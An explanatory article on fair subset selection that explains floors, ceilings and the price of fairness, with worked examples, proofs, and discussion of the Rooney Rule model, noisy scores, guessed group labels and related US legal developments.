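# Fair subset selection with scored examples: balancing groups while keeping high-engagement or high-quality items

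## What a balanced, high-scoring subset is

Fair subset selection is the problem of choosing a few items from a large pool so that the chosen items score well and no group is nearly left out. The problem arises in social feeds, search engines, hiring portals and the assembly of training data for AI models. In most of these settings, each item has a score that estimates its worth. The usual method, top-k selection, keeps the k highest-scoring items regardless of group.

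Suppose a feed has twenty places and a pool of 400 posts, 300 in English and 100 in Spanish. Each post has a score, the number of clicks it should draw per thousand views. The top English posts score 100, 99.5, 99 and so on, and the top Spanish posts score 91, 90, 89 and so on. Top-k selection keeps nineteen English posts and one Spanish post. Spanish posts make up a quarter of the pool but only a twentieth of the feed, even though the next four Spanish posts score just one to four points below the cut-off of 91.

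A selective cut-off magnifies small gaps like this one. If two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width but one group averages half a standard deviation lower, a cut-off that admits 50% of the higher-scoring group admits 31% of the other. A stricter cut-off that admits 5% of the higher-scoring group admits only 1.6% of the other.

### The general problem

An item is anything the selector can keep or drop, such as a post, a job applicant, a photograph or a training example. Its utility score is a single number that measures how much it is worth keeping. A group is the set of items that share a value of some attribute, such as language, gender, topic or class label. A floor is the smallest number of items from a group that the selection may contain, and a ceiling is the largest.

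Stoyanovich, Yang and Jagadish, in *Online Set Selection with Fairness and Diversity Constraints* (2018), put these parts together in a form general enough for most of the cases that matter. Given N items, choose K of them so as to

maximize the sum of the chosen items' scores, subject to floor_i ≤ k_i ≤ ceil_i for every group i, and k_1 + k_2 + … + k_d = K,

where d is the number of groups and k_i is the number of items chosen from group i. Each item belongs to exactly one group, so a selector who cares about both gender and race can treat every combination of the two as a group of its own. The problem has a solution only if the floors add up to no more than K, the ceilings add up to at least K, and no floor exceeds the number of items its group has in the pool. When those conditions hold, a walk down the sorted list that skips certain items finds the best answer.

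### What floors and ceilings can express

Equal shares give every group K/d places, which in the feed means ten English and ten Spanish posts. Proportional shares give each group the same fraction of the places as it has of the pool, or K × n_i/N places, where n_i is the group's size. In the feed, that means fifteen English and five Spanish posts. This number is often not whole, and Stoyanovich and colleagues then round it down for the floor and up for the ceiling. One of their test pools, the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans in 2016, includes 27 women. With twenty places, the women's proportional share would be 1.35, which gives a floor of one and a ceiling of two, while their equal share would be ten.

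A selection can therefore achieve both proportional and equal presence only when the groups are the same size. *FINS Auditing Framework* (Cachel and Rundensteiner, 2022), a toolkit for checking selected subsets, measures each one separately. For proportional presence, it calculates the share of each group's members that were selected, then divides the lowest of these selection rates by the highest. For equal presence, it divides the smallest share of the subset held by any group by the largest. Both measures run from 0 to 1. Selecting fifteen English and five Spanish posts scores 1 on the proportional measure and 0.33 on the equal one, while selecting ten of each scores 0.33 and 1.

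Minimum presence is a weaker requirement that sets a floor of one for every group, or a higher floor, such as five, where a single representative would look like tokenism. A selector can also start from equal or proportional shares and let each group vary by a fixed number of places in either direction. Mehrotra and Celis (2021), in *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes*, instead cap each group at K(1 − α) + Kαt, where K is the number of places, t is the group's target share, and α ranges from 0, which leaves the selection free, to 1, which forces the target exactly. For example, when α is 0.5, a group with a target of one half can take at most fifteen of twenty places.

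The 80% rule comes from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's hiring guidelines (EEOC, 1978). Under it, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. For two groups and a fixed K, the rule sets a floor and a ceiling on each group's count. In a feed with 100 places, any number of Spanish posts from 22 to 29 would pass. With 20 places, only a count of five passes, because at four the ratio of the selection rates drops to 0.75, and at six the English posts' rate falls below four-fifths of the Spanish posts' rate. With three or more groups, each group's allowed count depends on the others, so a designer has to choose a band of selection rates narrow enough to guarantee that the rule holds.

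Computer scientists tend to state the rule more firmly than the regulation does. Cachel and Rundensteiner write that disparate impact "is present" whenever the ratio falls below 0.80. Under the regulation, such a ratio is only evidence of disparate impact. Smaller differences may also count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count if they rest on small numbers. This last exception matters in the twenty-place feed, where one post moves the ratio from 1 to 0.75.

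The 80% rule is also losing its legal basis. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The opinion, by the department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), names the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the rule. In July, the National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, effective January 2027. By October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal was at the White House for review. People can still use the ratio to assess a feed or a dataset, where employment law never applied.

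### Where the scores come from

In feeds, the score is usually predicted engagement. A current example is the "For You" feed of the social network X, whose code is public. For each post, a model estimates the probability of each of fifteen user actions, from likes, replies and reposts to blocks and reports, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The documentation in xAI's *X algorithm* describes the final score as a weighted combination of those estimates.

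The score can also be a quality rating from a human judge or from a model trained to imitate one. For captioned pictures, it is often image-text similarity. A model converts the picture and the caption into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and the score measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. For training data, the score may be an estimate of how much including an example would improve a model, or how much leaving it out would hurt performance.

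The choice of score can determine the balance between groups before anyone sets a minimum for each. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) gives an invented example with eight college applicants, four of them women, and four interview places. One score adds up school grades and two test results, and its top four include one woman. Another predicts success in humanities majors from past students' records, and its top four include at least three women. An admissions office that debates only quotas therefore overlooks the choice of score, which affects the balance most.

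### Value item by item and value as a set

The problem stated above adds up scores, so an item contributes the same amount whichever other items are selected. This is convenient but plainly wrong for some purposes. Suppose a digest has room for two articles. Articles A and B each cover the same three events, and article C covers one other event. If an article's score is the number of events it covers, A and B have the highest total, six, but a reader would learn about only three events from them, compared with four from A and C.

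This second kind of value, called coverage, is how much of the pool, or how many of its distinct kinds of item, the subset represents. Many measures of coverage are submodular functions, in which an added item contributes less the more the set already holds. *Maximizing Submodular Functions for Recommendation in the Presence of Biases* (2023) distinguishes value that adds up item by item from value that depends on the whole set. It points out that several earlier results in favor of group constraints assumed the first kind, so they may not hold for the second.

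Systems still score items one by one partly for engineering reasons. PPC Land notes that X's model scores each post without access to the others in the batch, which keeps scores consistent and lets the company store and reuse them. But this also means the model can't lower a post's score for being nearly identical to another in the batch.

### Having the whole pool, or one item at a time

What a selector can achieve depends on when it sees the items and their scores. In offline selection, it sees all of them before choosing. In online selection, items arrive one at a time and the selector must permanently accept or reject each as it arrives, like an employer who has to answer each applicant on the spot. Streaming selection falls between the two because the selector makes a single pass with a small memory but can drop items it kept earlier. Stoyanovich and colleagues also use "streaming" for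 the online case, and they study a compromise in which the selector keeps a waiting list of modest size, as in college admissions.

Floors are harder to meet well when decisions are final. An online selector that passes over Spanish posts to wait for a better one may reach the end of the stream and have to take whatever Spanish post comes last, which meets the floor but lowers the score.

### Measuring the cost

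The standard measure of how much constraints reduce a subset's value is the utility ratio, the value of the best subset that meets the constraints divided by the value of the best unconstrained subset. Mehrotra and Celis compute it from averages over many randomly drawn pools, and call the unconstrained selector "Blind". One minus the utility ratio is the price of fairness. The term comes from *The Price of Fairness*, in which Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis studied how a central planner divides resources among several parties. *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) restates their 2011 definition as the relative loss of efficiency compared with the solution that maximizes total utility.

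For the feed under proportional shares, the arithmetic is 1,892.5 / 1,905.5 = 0.993, a price of 0.7%. The other constraints compare as follows.

| Constraint on the twenty places | English posts | Spanish posts | Total score | Utility ratio | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (top-k selection) | 19 | 1 | 1,905.5 | 1 | 0 |
| At least three from each group | 17 | 3 | 1,902 | 0.998 | 0.2% |
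| Proportional shares, or the 80% rule | 15 | 5 | 1,892.5 | 0.993 | 0.7% |
| Equal shares | 10 | 10 | 1,842.5 | 0.967 | 3.3% |

The loss in points grows faster than the number of swaps, because each further swap replaces a better English post with a weaker Spanish one. The first four swaps lose 13 points in total, and the next five lose 50.

These percentages can mislead because they depend on where the scale starts. Subtracting 80 from every score in the feed changes no ranking or selection, but it raises the percentage loss from equal shares from 3.3% to about 21%. The difference in total score remains 63 points. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025), a study of hiring algorithms, reports its price of fairness as both a ratio and a difference, which is good practice wherever zero on the scale has no natural meaning.

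Position matters too if readers look mostly at the top of a list. Zehlike and colleagues also give a version of utility that discounts each score by its place in the list. In the admissions case, proportional representation by sex replaces a man who scores 10 with a woman who scores 8, so the total falls from 47 to 45, or by 4.3%. The discounted total falls by only 2.7% because the swap happens in fourth place.

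Researchers measure other losses besides lost score. A constraint can reduce coverage by excluding the only items that represented some part of the pool. When the subset is used to train a model, the loss that matters is in the model's accuracy, either on average or on the group where it does worst (its worst-group accuracy). A training set with a lower total score may produce a more accurate model.

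Stoyanovich and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean how close an online selection's total score comes to the best total achievable under the same constraints, after subtracting the pool's lowest score from each person's score. In their example, the two chosen people score 225 and 200, the best permissible pair scores 300 and 250, and the minimum is 100, so "accuracy" is 225/350, or 64%. The term can be misleading in this literature because here it does not refer to a model's predictions. They call the utility ratio "quality."

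### Why constrain a selection at all

When the items are people, the usual reason for balancing groups is representation. Cachel and Rundensteiner cite reporting that AI recruiting tools often leave women off shortlists because of gaps in their employment. Zehlike and colleagues hold that fairness applies mainly to data about people, and they have a point, since leaving out a Spanish post does not wrong the post. The case for balancing posts or photographs rests on the people who use the result, such as Spanish-speaking readers who find only one item in the feed that they can read. For training data, the worry is that the model will work badly for whichever group the selection underrepresents.

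One objection to quotas is that they pass over higher-scoring items. The Justice Department makes the sharpest version of it, saying that the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination and that its own opinion will let businesses "hire based on performance". The objection is right about the arithmetic. Proportional shares in the feed replace four English posts that score between 91 and 92.5 with four Spanish posts that score between 87 and 90. A better algorithm cannot avoid this, because a constraint can never raise the highest achievable utility, so the utility ratio never exceeds 1.

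A defender of floors therefore has to argue either that the loss in total score is small and worth accepting, or that the score doesn't quite measure what the selector wants. Someone might make the second argument because they suspect that the scores understate one group's value, or that the items are worth more together than the sum of their scores. If they are right, a balanced subset could be better than the one with the highest total score.

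## Choosing from a complete list: floors and ceilings on a ranking

A selector who has every item and score in hand can meet floors and ceilings in a single pass down the sorted list. The offline algorithm of Stoyanovich and colleagues starts from a quantity they call slack, the number of places that remain after setting aside enough to meet every floor:

slack = K − (floor_1 + floor_2 + … + floor_d).

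The selector then reads the items from the highest score to the lowest and applies the same test to each one:

1. If the item's group is still below its floor, take the item.
2. Otherwise, if the group is below its ceiling and some slack remains, take the item and reduce the slack by one.
3. Otherwise, skip the item.

The pass ends when the selector has K items. Suppose K is 3 and each of two groups must get at least one place. The four best items are three from group A, with scores of 9, 8 and 7, and one from group B, with a score of 6. The floors add up to two, so the slack is one.

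| Score | Group | Decision | Slack left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | A | Take, to meet A's floor | 1 |
| 8 | A | Take, using the slack | 0 |
| 7 | A | Skip | 0 |
| 6 | B | Take, to meet B's floor | 0 |

The selection totals 23, against 24 for top-k selection, so the price of fairness is 1/24, or 4.2%. The selector skips the item scoring 7 even though a place is free, because that place is reserved to meet B's floor.

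In the twenty-place feed with at least three posts in each language, the floors reserve six places and leave a slack of fourteen. The first three English posts meet the English floor, and the next fourteen use up the slack. The selector then skips every English post until it has found the Spanish posts that score 91, 90 and 89. By that point it has read about 25 of the 400 posts.

The selector stops at the lowest-scoring item it keeps, so no method that reads in score order could stop sooner. In the worst case, that item is at the bottom and the selector reads the whole list. Stoyanovich and colleagues checked how often this happens on four real rankings, including 357 astronauts ordered by hours in space and 11,341 people ordered by the popularity of their Wikipedia pages. The selector seldom reached the end, particularly when K was small.

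### Why no permitted selection scores higher

Stoyanovich and colleagues state as a theorem that their algorithm finds the highest total score the constraints allow, and they call the proof straightforward. The proof uses an exchange argument, which turns any other selection that meets the constraints into the algorithm's selection through swaps that never lower the total.

The first swaps are within a group. If the other selection includes a lower-scoring member of a group and leaves out a higher-scoring one, exchanging them keeps the group's count the same and cannot lower the total. After enough of these swaps, the other selection holds the highest-scoring members of each group, up to some number. The algorithm's selection already has this form, because once the selector skips one member of a group, it skips all the later ones too.

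If the two selections still differ, the other one has more members of some group A and fewer of some group B than the algorithm's selection, since both contain K items. Let a be the other selection's lowest-scoring member of A, and let b be the highest-scoring member of B that it leaves out. Replacing a with b breaks no constraint. The algorithm's selection meets A's floor and B's ceiling, so the other selection, which started with more of A and fewer of B, still meets both after the swap.

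It remains to show that b scores at least as much as a. The other selection meets B's floor without b, so the algorithm must have used slack to take b. If a had come before b in the list, the algorithm would have taken a, because there would still have been slack and A was below its ceiling. The algorithm left a out, so b came first and scores at least as much. Each such replacement brings the other selection one item closer to the algorithm's, so repeating the step turns it into the algorithm's selection without ever lowering its total score.

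The argument works only if the total score is the sum of the item scores and the groups do not overlap. When each item belongs to one group, replacing a with b changes only two group counts. If an item belongs to several groups, the swap could also violate a constraint on a third group.

### How much a floor can cost

For two groups, it is possible to bound the price of fairness without knowing the scores. Suppose that the only constraint is a floor for group B and that no score is negative. The top-k selection holds t members of A, and the floor forces m of them out. The best permitted selection drops the m lowest-scoring of those t members and adds the next m members of B. Therefore

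price of fairness = (total of the m dropped scores − total of the m added scores) / (top-k total)

≤ (total of the m dropped scores) / (total of A's t scores)

≤ m/t.

The first inequality holds because the added scores are at least zero and A's t scores are part of the top-k total. The second holds because the average of the m lowest of t numbers cannot exceed the average of all t.

The share of the total score lost to the floor reaches m/t when A's t members all have the same score and every member of B scores zero. If twenty English posts score 100 each and the Spanish posts score zero, a floor of five Spanish posts loses 5/20 of the total score, or 25%. If top-k selection contains nobody from B, t equals K and the loss can't exceed the share of places reserved for B. A designer can therefore say in advance that reserving a tenth of the places will lose at most a tenth of the total score.

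The actual loss in total score is usually far below this limit. In the four-item example, m/t is one third and the loss is 4.2%. Requiring equal shares in the feed removes nine of the nineteen English posts, which gives a limit of 47%, but the loss is only 3.3% because the replacements score almost as much as the posts they displace. If the average replacement scores r times as much as the average dropped item, the same derivation gives a tighter limit of (m/t)(1 − r). In the feed, the dropped posts average 93 and their replacements average 86, so the tighter limit is 3.6%.

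Neither limit is guaranteed to hold when scores can be negative. For instance, if a feed subtracts points for predicted blocks and reports, a replacement post could score below zero, and the loss could then exceed m/t.

### Why the gap between groups matters

Stoyanovich and colleagues tested how much equal shares lower the scores of the selected items. They used two synthetic pools of 10,000 items each, split evenly between two groups, with scores drawn from bell curves of the same width. The group means were 0.1 apart in one pool and 0.5 apart in the other. As they expected, equal shares lowered scores more in the pool with the wider gap, where the selector had to accept lower-scoring items to fill the weaker group's half.

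A wider gap between the groups' mean scores raises both the number of swaps and the loss from each swap. Suppose the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 1 and the selector keeps 1,000 of the 10,000 items. If the means are 0.1 apart, top-k selection takes about 544 items from the stronger group and 456 from the weaker one. Equal shares then require 44 swaps, which lose an average of 0.05 points each, or about 2 points in all. If the means are 0.5 apart, top-k selection takes about 710 and 290. Equal shares then require 210 swaps, which lose an average of 0.26 points each, or about 54 points in all, so a gap five times as wide causes roughly 25 times the loss.

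The loss in total score depends on the size of the gap between groups relative to the spread of scores within them. A gap of 0.5 would hardly matter if scores within each group had a standard deviation of 10, because the two groups would be almost evenly mixed near the cut-off. The paper's conclusion that fairness and diversity usually reduce the total score only modestly is therefore a reasonable expectation when the groups' scores overlap heavily, but not when they are far apart.

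### Limiting the difference in average scores

Other kinds of fairness rule can eliminate nearly all of a selection's value. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) proves this for a rule on credit scores. In its model, a lender chooses which borrowers to serve and can serve any number of them. Repayment earns the lender a profit and raises the borrower's credit score, while default causes a loss and lowers the score. The rule requires the two groups' average scores after the lending round to differ by no more than a set amount, α, but does not set how many people from each group receive loans.

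In their worst case, half the population is in group A and always repays, while the other half is in group B and repays just often enough for the lender to break even. Without the rule, the lender serves everyone in A. But each repaid loan raises an A member's score, while loans to B barely change B's average, so the lender can keep the averages close only by turning most of A away. If a repaid loan raises a score by half the length of the scale, and the rule allows a difference of 5% of the scale, the lender can serve only about a tenth of A and loses about 90% of the profit. As α shrinks to zero, the price of fairness approaches 1.

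The m/t limit does not apply here, because the lender complies by not lending to good borrowers. Under a floor, by contrast, every item that loses its place is replaced by another item, which has its own score. The example also depends on a large gap in repayment rates between two groups that start with almost the same score, since one always repays and the other repays only about half the time.

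Jabbari and Wang extend the result to groups with nearly identical score distributions. They add to both groups a large majority of people whom the lender would never serve, so the original example involves only a small minority of each group. The extended result holds only under a very strict rule. If the minority is 1% of group A, and each repaid loan raises the borrower's score by half the length of the scale, then serving the whole minority moves A's average by only 0.5% of the scale. A limit of 5% would therefore cost the lender nothing.

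The paper's results for repeated lending are more favorable. If the lender keeps serving people whose scores should rise on average, both groups' scores climb toward the top of the scale and, under the paper's assumptions, the price becomes small or disappears. In a simulation with one million people and 100 rounds, this policy narrowed the gap and earned more than a policy that maximized immediate profit.

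### One scoring formula for everyone

Floors effectively give each group its own cut-off. With equal shares in the feed, an English post needs a score of 95.5 to get in, while a Spanish post needs only 82. When the items are people, this can be a legal problem. *Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-k Selection* (Cai) proposes avoiding separate cut-offs by changing the scoring formula so that ordinary top-k selection produces an acceptable balance.

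Cai's legal example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003, the city of New Haven, Connecticut, held promotion exams for firefighters, weighted 60% written and 40% oral. Of the 77 candidates for lieutenant, 34 passed, and the ten who qualified for immediate promotion were all white. The city threw out the results because it feared a lawsuit over the exams' disparate impact. The Court ruled that this was racial discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost if sued. The Court also noted that federal law forbids employers to adjust test scores by race, which is more directly relevant to separate cut-offs.

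*Ricci* offers only limited support for changing the formula instead. New Haven also argued that weighting the two parts differently would have let it consider Black candidates for the open posts. The Court rejected this because the city had no evidence that the 60/40 weighting was arbitrary or that the alternative was an equally valid test of qualifications. An employer would therefore need a better reason for new weights than their effect on the balance between groups.

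The law is also unsettled on whether neutral rules with a racial aim are constitutional. In February 2024, the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to the admissions policy of a selective public high school in Virginia, which left the question open, according to the National Law Review. Education Week's *Supreme Court Declines Case on Selective High School* (2024) reports that the challengers had asked whether racial balancing is any more acceptable when a school achieves it through "ostensibly neutral criteria". Searching for weights that produce a target share of each race comes close to that description.

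The method applies to scores that are weighted sums of several attributes. In Cai's invented example, a college gives grades and SAT results equal weight and admits the top 500 applicants. Only 150 are women, but the college wants at least 200. An algorithm looks for weights between 0.45 and 0.55 that meet the target, and reports failure if there are none. The college might then accept a larger change, such as 0.6 for grades and 0.4 for the SAT.

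Small changes in weights matter only when they reverse the order of two applicants near the cut-off. Suppose one applicant scores 0.7 for grades and 0.9 for the SAT, and another scores 0.9 and 0.65. With equal weights, the first leads by 0.80 to 0.775. The two tie when the weight on grades is about 0.556, and at 0.6 the second leads by 0.80 to 0.78. With two attributes, an algorithm can slide the weight from one end of the permitted range to the other and recount the members of each group whenever the top k changes.

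*Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (Cai, 2026) points out that the smallest change to the weights that achieves balance leaves the scoring formula exactly at a tie, so a tiny shift back toward the original weights undoes the balance. Cai suggests instead choosing the formula whose selection loses the least total score under the original weights, then moving the new weights away from the nearest tie.

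Finding a fair formula is much harder than applying floors, which takes only a sort and one pass down the list. Cai shows that, under a standard conjecture, no algorithm can handle every case with three or more attributes in time that grows much more slowly than the square of the number of candidates. Doubling the pool would roughly quadruple the work. With no limit on the number of attributes, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. Widening the permitted range for a group's share does not remove the difficulty.

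These results do not rule out faster methods when k is much smaller than the pool, and Cai's algorithms exploit this case. On exam scores in three subjects from 384,977 Indian students, they ran thousands of times faster than an earlier method. Ties make the problem harder when there are many overlapping groups, because the selector must find a combination of tied candidates that satisfies every group's limits. Cai proves that even checking a single given formula is NP-hard in that case, although it is easy when both k and the number of groups are small.

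Even a perfect search often finds no formula that meets the limits. Cai tested the method on records of 7,214 defendants in Florida, 51% of them Black, scored on six attributes such as the number of prior offenses. The top 50 had to be between 40% and 60% Black. Cai began with 44 formulas that missed this range and looked for nearby ones that met it.

| Largest change allowed in each weight | Formulas with a fair alternative | Smallest average loss of total score |
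|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 3 of 44 | 0.09% |
| 0.05 | 8 of 44 | 0.35% |
| 0.075 | 18 of 44 | 2.2% |

The losses look small partly because the averages leave out every formula that had no fair alternative. Floors and ceilings would have produced a permitted selection in all 44 cases. Where a fair formula did exist, their total would have been at least as high, because the offline algorithm chooses the best permitted selection and the new formula's selection is one of the options. New weights can also reorder people within a group, so a woman admitted under the old formula may lose her place to another woman. Floors never do this, because they always take the highest-scoring members of each group first.

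## When scores or group labels are wrong: the Rooney Rule model

A floor can never raise a selection's total score, but it can raise the selection's true worth if the scores understate one group. The best-known example is the Rooney Rule, which the National Football League (NFL) adopted in 2002 because it had so few African American head coaches. It required teams hiring a head coach to interview at least one minority candidate. In 2020 the league raised the minimum to two, according to *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020). Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and other companies have adopted versions of the rule.

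Defenders of the rule argue that implicit bias, an unconscious tendency to underrate members of some groups, keeps strong candidates off shortlists. Critics reply that a shortlist of only majority candidates may contain the best people. In *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) built a mathematical model to work out when each side is right.

### How a floor can correct a biased score

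Suppose a selector has three places to fill. Group A's candidates are worth 10, 8 and 6. Group B's are worth 9, 7 and 5, but the selector sees them at half their value, as 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5.

| Floor for group B | True worth of those selected | Total true worth | Total measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 8, 6 | 24 | 24 |
| One | 10, 8, 9 | 27 | 22.5 |
| Two | 10, 9, 7 | 26 | 18 |
| Three | 9, 7, 5 | 21 | 10.5 |

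A floor of one lowers the total score by 6.25%, but it raises the total true worth by 12.5% and yields the three best candidates. A floor of two is still better than no floor, but a floor of three is worse than none.

If the selector's scores were correct, the last column would also give the true totals, and every floor would lower the total. The floor of one replaces a candidate worth 6 with one who appears to be worth 4.5, so it helps only if the selector underestimates group B candidates by a factor of more than 6/4.5, or about 1.33.

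### When one reserved place helps

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, an employer must decide whether to adopt the rule before seeing any scores. For every applicant from group A there are α applicants from group B, where α is at most 1. Each applicant's true worth is drawn at random from the same power law, in which the chance that it is at least t is 1/t^(1+δ). Under a power law, a few applicants are worth far more than the rest, as with scientists' citations or musicians' sales. A smaller δ widens the gaps at the top.

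The hiring committee sees group A's worth correctly, divides group B's worth by a bias factor β, and shortlists the candidates who then look best. If they all come from A, the rule replaces the lowest-ranked of them with the top-ranked candidate from B. For a shortlist of two and a large pool, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the rule raises the shortlist's expected true worth if and only if

α^(1−q) × [1 − (1 + 1/c)^(−q) × (1 + q/(1 + c))] > q × (1 + c)^(−1−q),

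where q = δ/(1 + δ) and c = α/β^(1+δ).

Up to a common factor, the left side is the expected worth of the B candidate who comes in, and the right side is that of the A candidate who goes out. Both sides count only the cases in which the rule changes the shortlist. When δ is 1, the condition gives these thresholds:

| B applicants per 100 A applicants | Bias factor above which the rule helps |
|---|---|
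| 100 | 1.85 |
| 50 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 8.9 |
| 25 or fewer | None |

In the last row, the rule doesn't help even if the committee ranks every A candidate above every B candidate. With bias that extreme, the rule always replaces the second-best A candidate with the best B candidate. When δ is 1, the second-best A candidate is worth half as much as the best A candidate, on average. The best B candidate is worth √α times as much as the best A candidate, which is half or less when α is at most 0.25.

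Lowering δ makes the second-best A candidate weaker relative to the best, which favors the rule. But it also spreads the candidates further apart, so the bias changes their order less often, which works against the rule. With 30 B applicants per 100 A applicants and a bias factor of 10, the rule helps when δ is 1 and hurts when δ is 0.5.

If reserving one place helps on a shortlist of a given length, it also helps on a shortlist one place longer.

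### Floors in longer lists

Reserving one of every two places for group B is a strong measure when B is small. With 25 B applicants per 100 A applicants, B makes up a fifth of the pool but is guaranteed half the shortlist. *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2020) instead sets floors in proportion to the group's size. If B makes up a quarter of the pool, it must hold about a quarter of the top 20 positions, a quarter of the top 40, and so on down the ranking.

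These floors don't require an estimate of the bias factor. If true worth has the same distribution in both groups, B's expected share of the true top positions equals its share of the pool, whatever that distribution is. The bias shrinks every B score by the same factor, which preserves the order within B, so the floor brings in B's strongest members. Floors also work against deliberate underscoring, which would defeat any fixed correction to the scores.

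Suppose 1,000 candidates, half in group A and half in group B, compete for 100 places, and true worth ranges evenly from 0 to 1 in each group. A selector who sees group B's members at half their true worth picks the top 100 members of A, whose true worth averages about 0.90. Under a proportional floor, the selector picks the top 50 from each group, and the average rises to about 0.95, almost exactly the best possible. Celis and colleagues prove that, when worth ranges evenly like this, the remaining shortfall shrinks toward zero as the number of places grows.

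Chance unbalances small shortlists more than large ones. With equal pools, the two best candidates come from the same group about half the time, so a floor of one in a shortlist of two often excludes someone better. Among the best 100 of 1,000 candidates, each group's count falls between 40 and 60 about 97% of the time.

Celis and colleagues also tested their floors on scores from India's 2009 engineering entrance exam, the same data that Cai used. They treated the exam scores as true worth, cut the women's scores to a half or a quarter of their original values, and ranked 100 candidates out of 1,000. The floors raised the true worth of the ranking as long as they did not exceed the women's share of the pool. When the researchers left the women's scores alone, only very high floors caused a noticeable loss.

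A proportional floor can still be too high. In another simulation, Celis and colleagues assumed that the exam understated women's ability, and scaled up the women's true worth until its average matched the men's. Women made up about 25% of the test-takers. Floors between 11% and 19.4% raised the average worth of the 10,000 students admitted, with the largest gain at 15%. A floor of 25% lowered it, probably because the women's adjusted scores were still less spread out than the men's, so fewer women were at the very top.

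### Whether the gap is real

The case for these floors rests on the assumption that the groups are equally strong, which scores alone cannot confirm. If group B's scores are half of group A's, the cause could be a bias factor of 2 or a real difference of the same size. Cachel and Rundensteiner treat this as a choice between two worldviews, one in which the groups are equal and the measurements are skewed, and one in which the scores are accurate. An auditor can use their toolkit to see which worldview each fairness measure relies on, but not to determine which one is true.

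Past decisions offer some evidence. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that if an employer has made m hires, N of them from group B, the most likely bias factor is

((m/N − 1) × α)^(1/(1+δ)).

Suppose the two pools are equal in size, δ is 1, and 4 of 20 hires came from B. The estimate is 2, which is above the threshold of 1.85 for a shortlist of two, so the employer should adopt the rule. If 5 of the 20 hires had come from B, the estimate would be 1.73 and the employer should not. A single hire reverses the advice, so the formula is a poor guide for any employer with a short record. It also assumes that the two groups have equally good candidates, so it would count a real difference as bias.

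Following people's performance after selection is more informative, but the average quality of B hires can be a misleading test for bias. More bias can lower that average, even though it makes B candidates clear a higher bar. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example in which each year's candidates, one from each group, are equally likely to be worth 1, 5, 9 or 13. A department that hires the B candidate only when they are more than twice as good as the A candidate gets B hires who average 10. A more biased department, which requires them to be more than three times as good, gets B hires who average 9.

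The NFL's record does not settle the question either. Celis and colleagues note that the proportion of African American coaches rose from 6% to 22% between 2002 and 2006. This increase in representation does not show whether teams interviewed stronger candidates. More than 20 coaches described problems with the rule to ESPN, according to *‘I don’t want to be the Rooney’* (Rhim, Kahler and Reid, 2026). The coach Brian Flores is suing the league, and in late November 2026 the two sides were still fighting over sealed notes from a 2018 diversity event, according to *NFL, Brian Flores Fight Over Sealed League Diversity Documents* (Kaplan, 2026).

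Requiring a minimum number of interviews per group also doesn't constrain who is hired. Celis and colleagues acknowledge that a hiring manager biased against a group can interview its members and still hire none of them. Some organizations therefore apply similar rules to the final selection, such as for board seats, according to *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022).

### When one group's scores are noisier

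Scores can be misleading even if they are right on average for every group. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) study scores that are less precise for one group. For instance, a university may judge applicants from domestic schools more precisely than applicants from abroad.

In this model, a score is an applicant's true quality plus a random error, and the typical size of the error depends on the group. Suppose true quality has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, while the errors have a standard deviation of 3 in one group and 0.2 in the other. An applicant who scores 3 then has an expected true quality of 2.9 in the precise group but only 1.2 in the noisy group, where most of a high score comes from random error.

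When a selector takes fewer than half the applicants, ranking by score favors the noisy group because its scores are more spread out. If the noisy group makes up 40% of the pool in this example and the selector takes the top tenth, that group fills about 93% of the places. Selecting the same fraction of each group instead raises the average true quality of those selected from about 1.57 to about 2.26. Emelianov and colleagues prove that, under the model's assumptions, equal selection rates always raise true quality unless the selector takes exactly half the pool, when they make no difference. The 80% rule never lowers true quality.

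This result supports floors for minorities less than it may seem to. Equal selection rates help here by limiting the group with noisier scores, which could well be the minority if evaluators have less experience with it. A floor for that group would have no effect, because it already has more than its share of places. A selector who knew the size of the errors would limit that group further and choose almost entirely from the group with more precise scores, for an average of about 2.47.

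Real differences between groups can also outweigh the benefit of equal selection rates. Emelianov and colleagues added artificial errors to the Indian exam scores and compared equal selection rates with ranking by score. When the women's errors were much larger than the men's and there were few places, equal rates raised the true quality of those selected by up to about 30%. When the errors were similar in size, equal rates lowered it by about 2%, because more men had very high scores.

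### When group labels are guesses

A selector needs group labels to enforce a floor, and often has to guess them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, has inferred borrowers' race from their last names and locations when checking lenders. Fairness methods still typically assume accurate labels, according to *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025).

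Mehrotra and Celis show that quotas based on wrong labels can make a selection less balanced. In one simulation, the minority makes up 40% of 500 candidates, and the selector wants to choose 100, half from each group. About 40% of the candidates labeled as minority actually belong to the majority, and about 10% of those labeled as majority belong to the minority. Taking 50 candidates with each label therefore yields about 30 + 5 = 35 minority members, compared with about 40 if the selector had ignored the labels.

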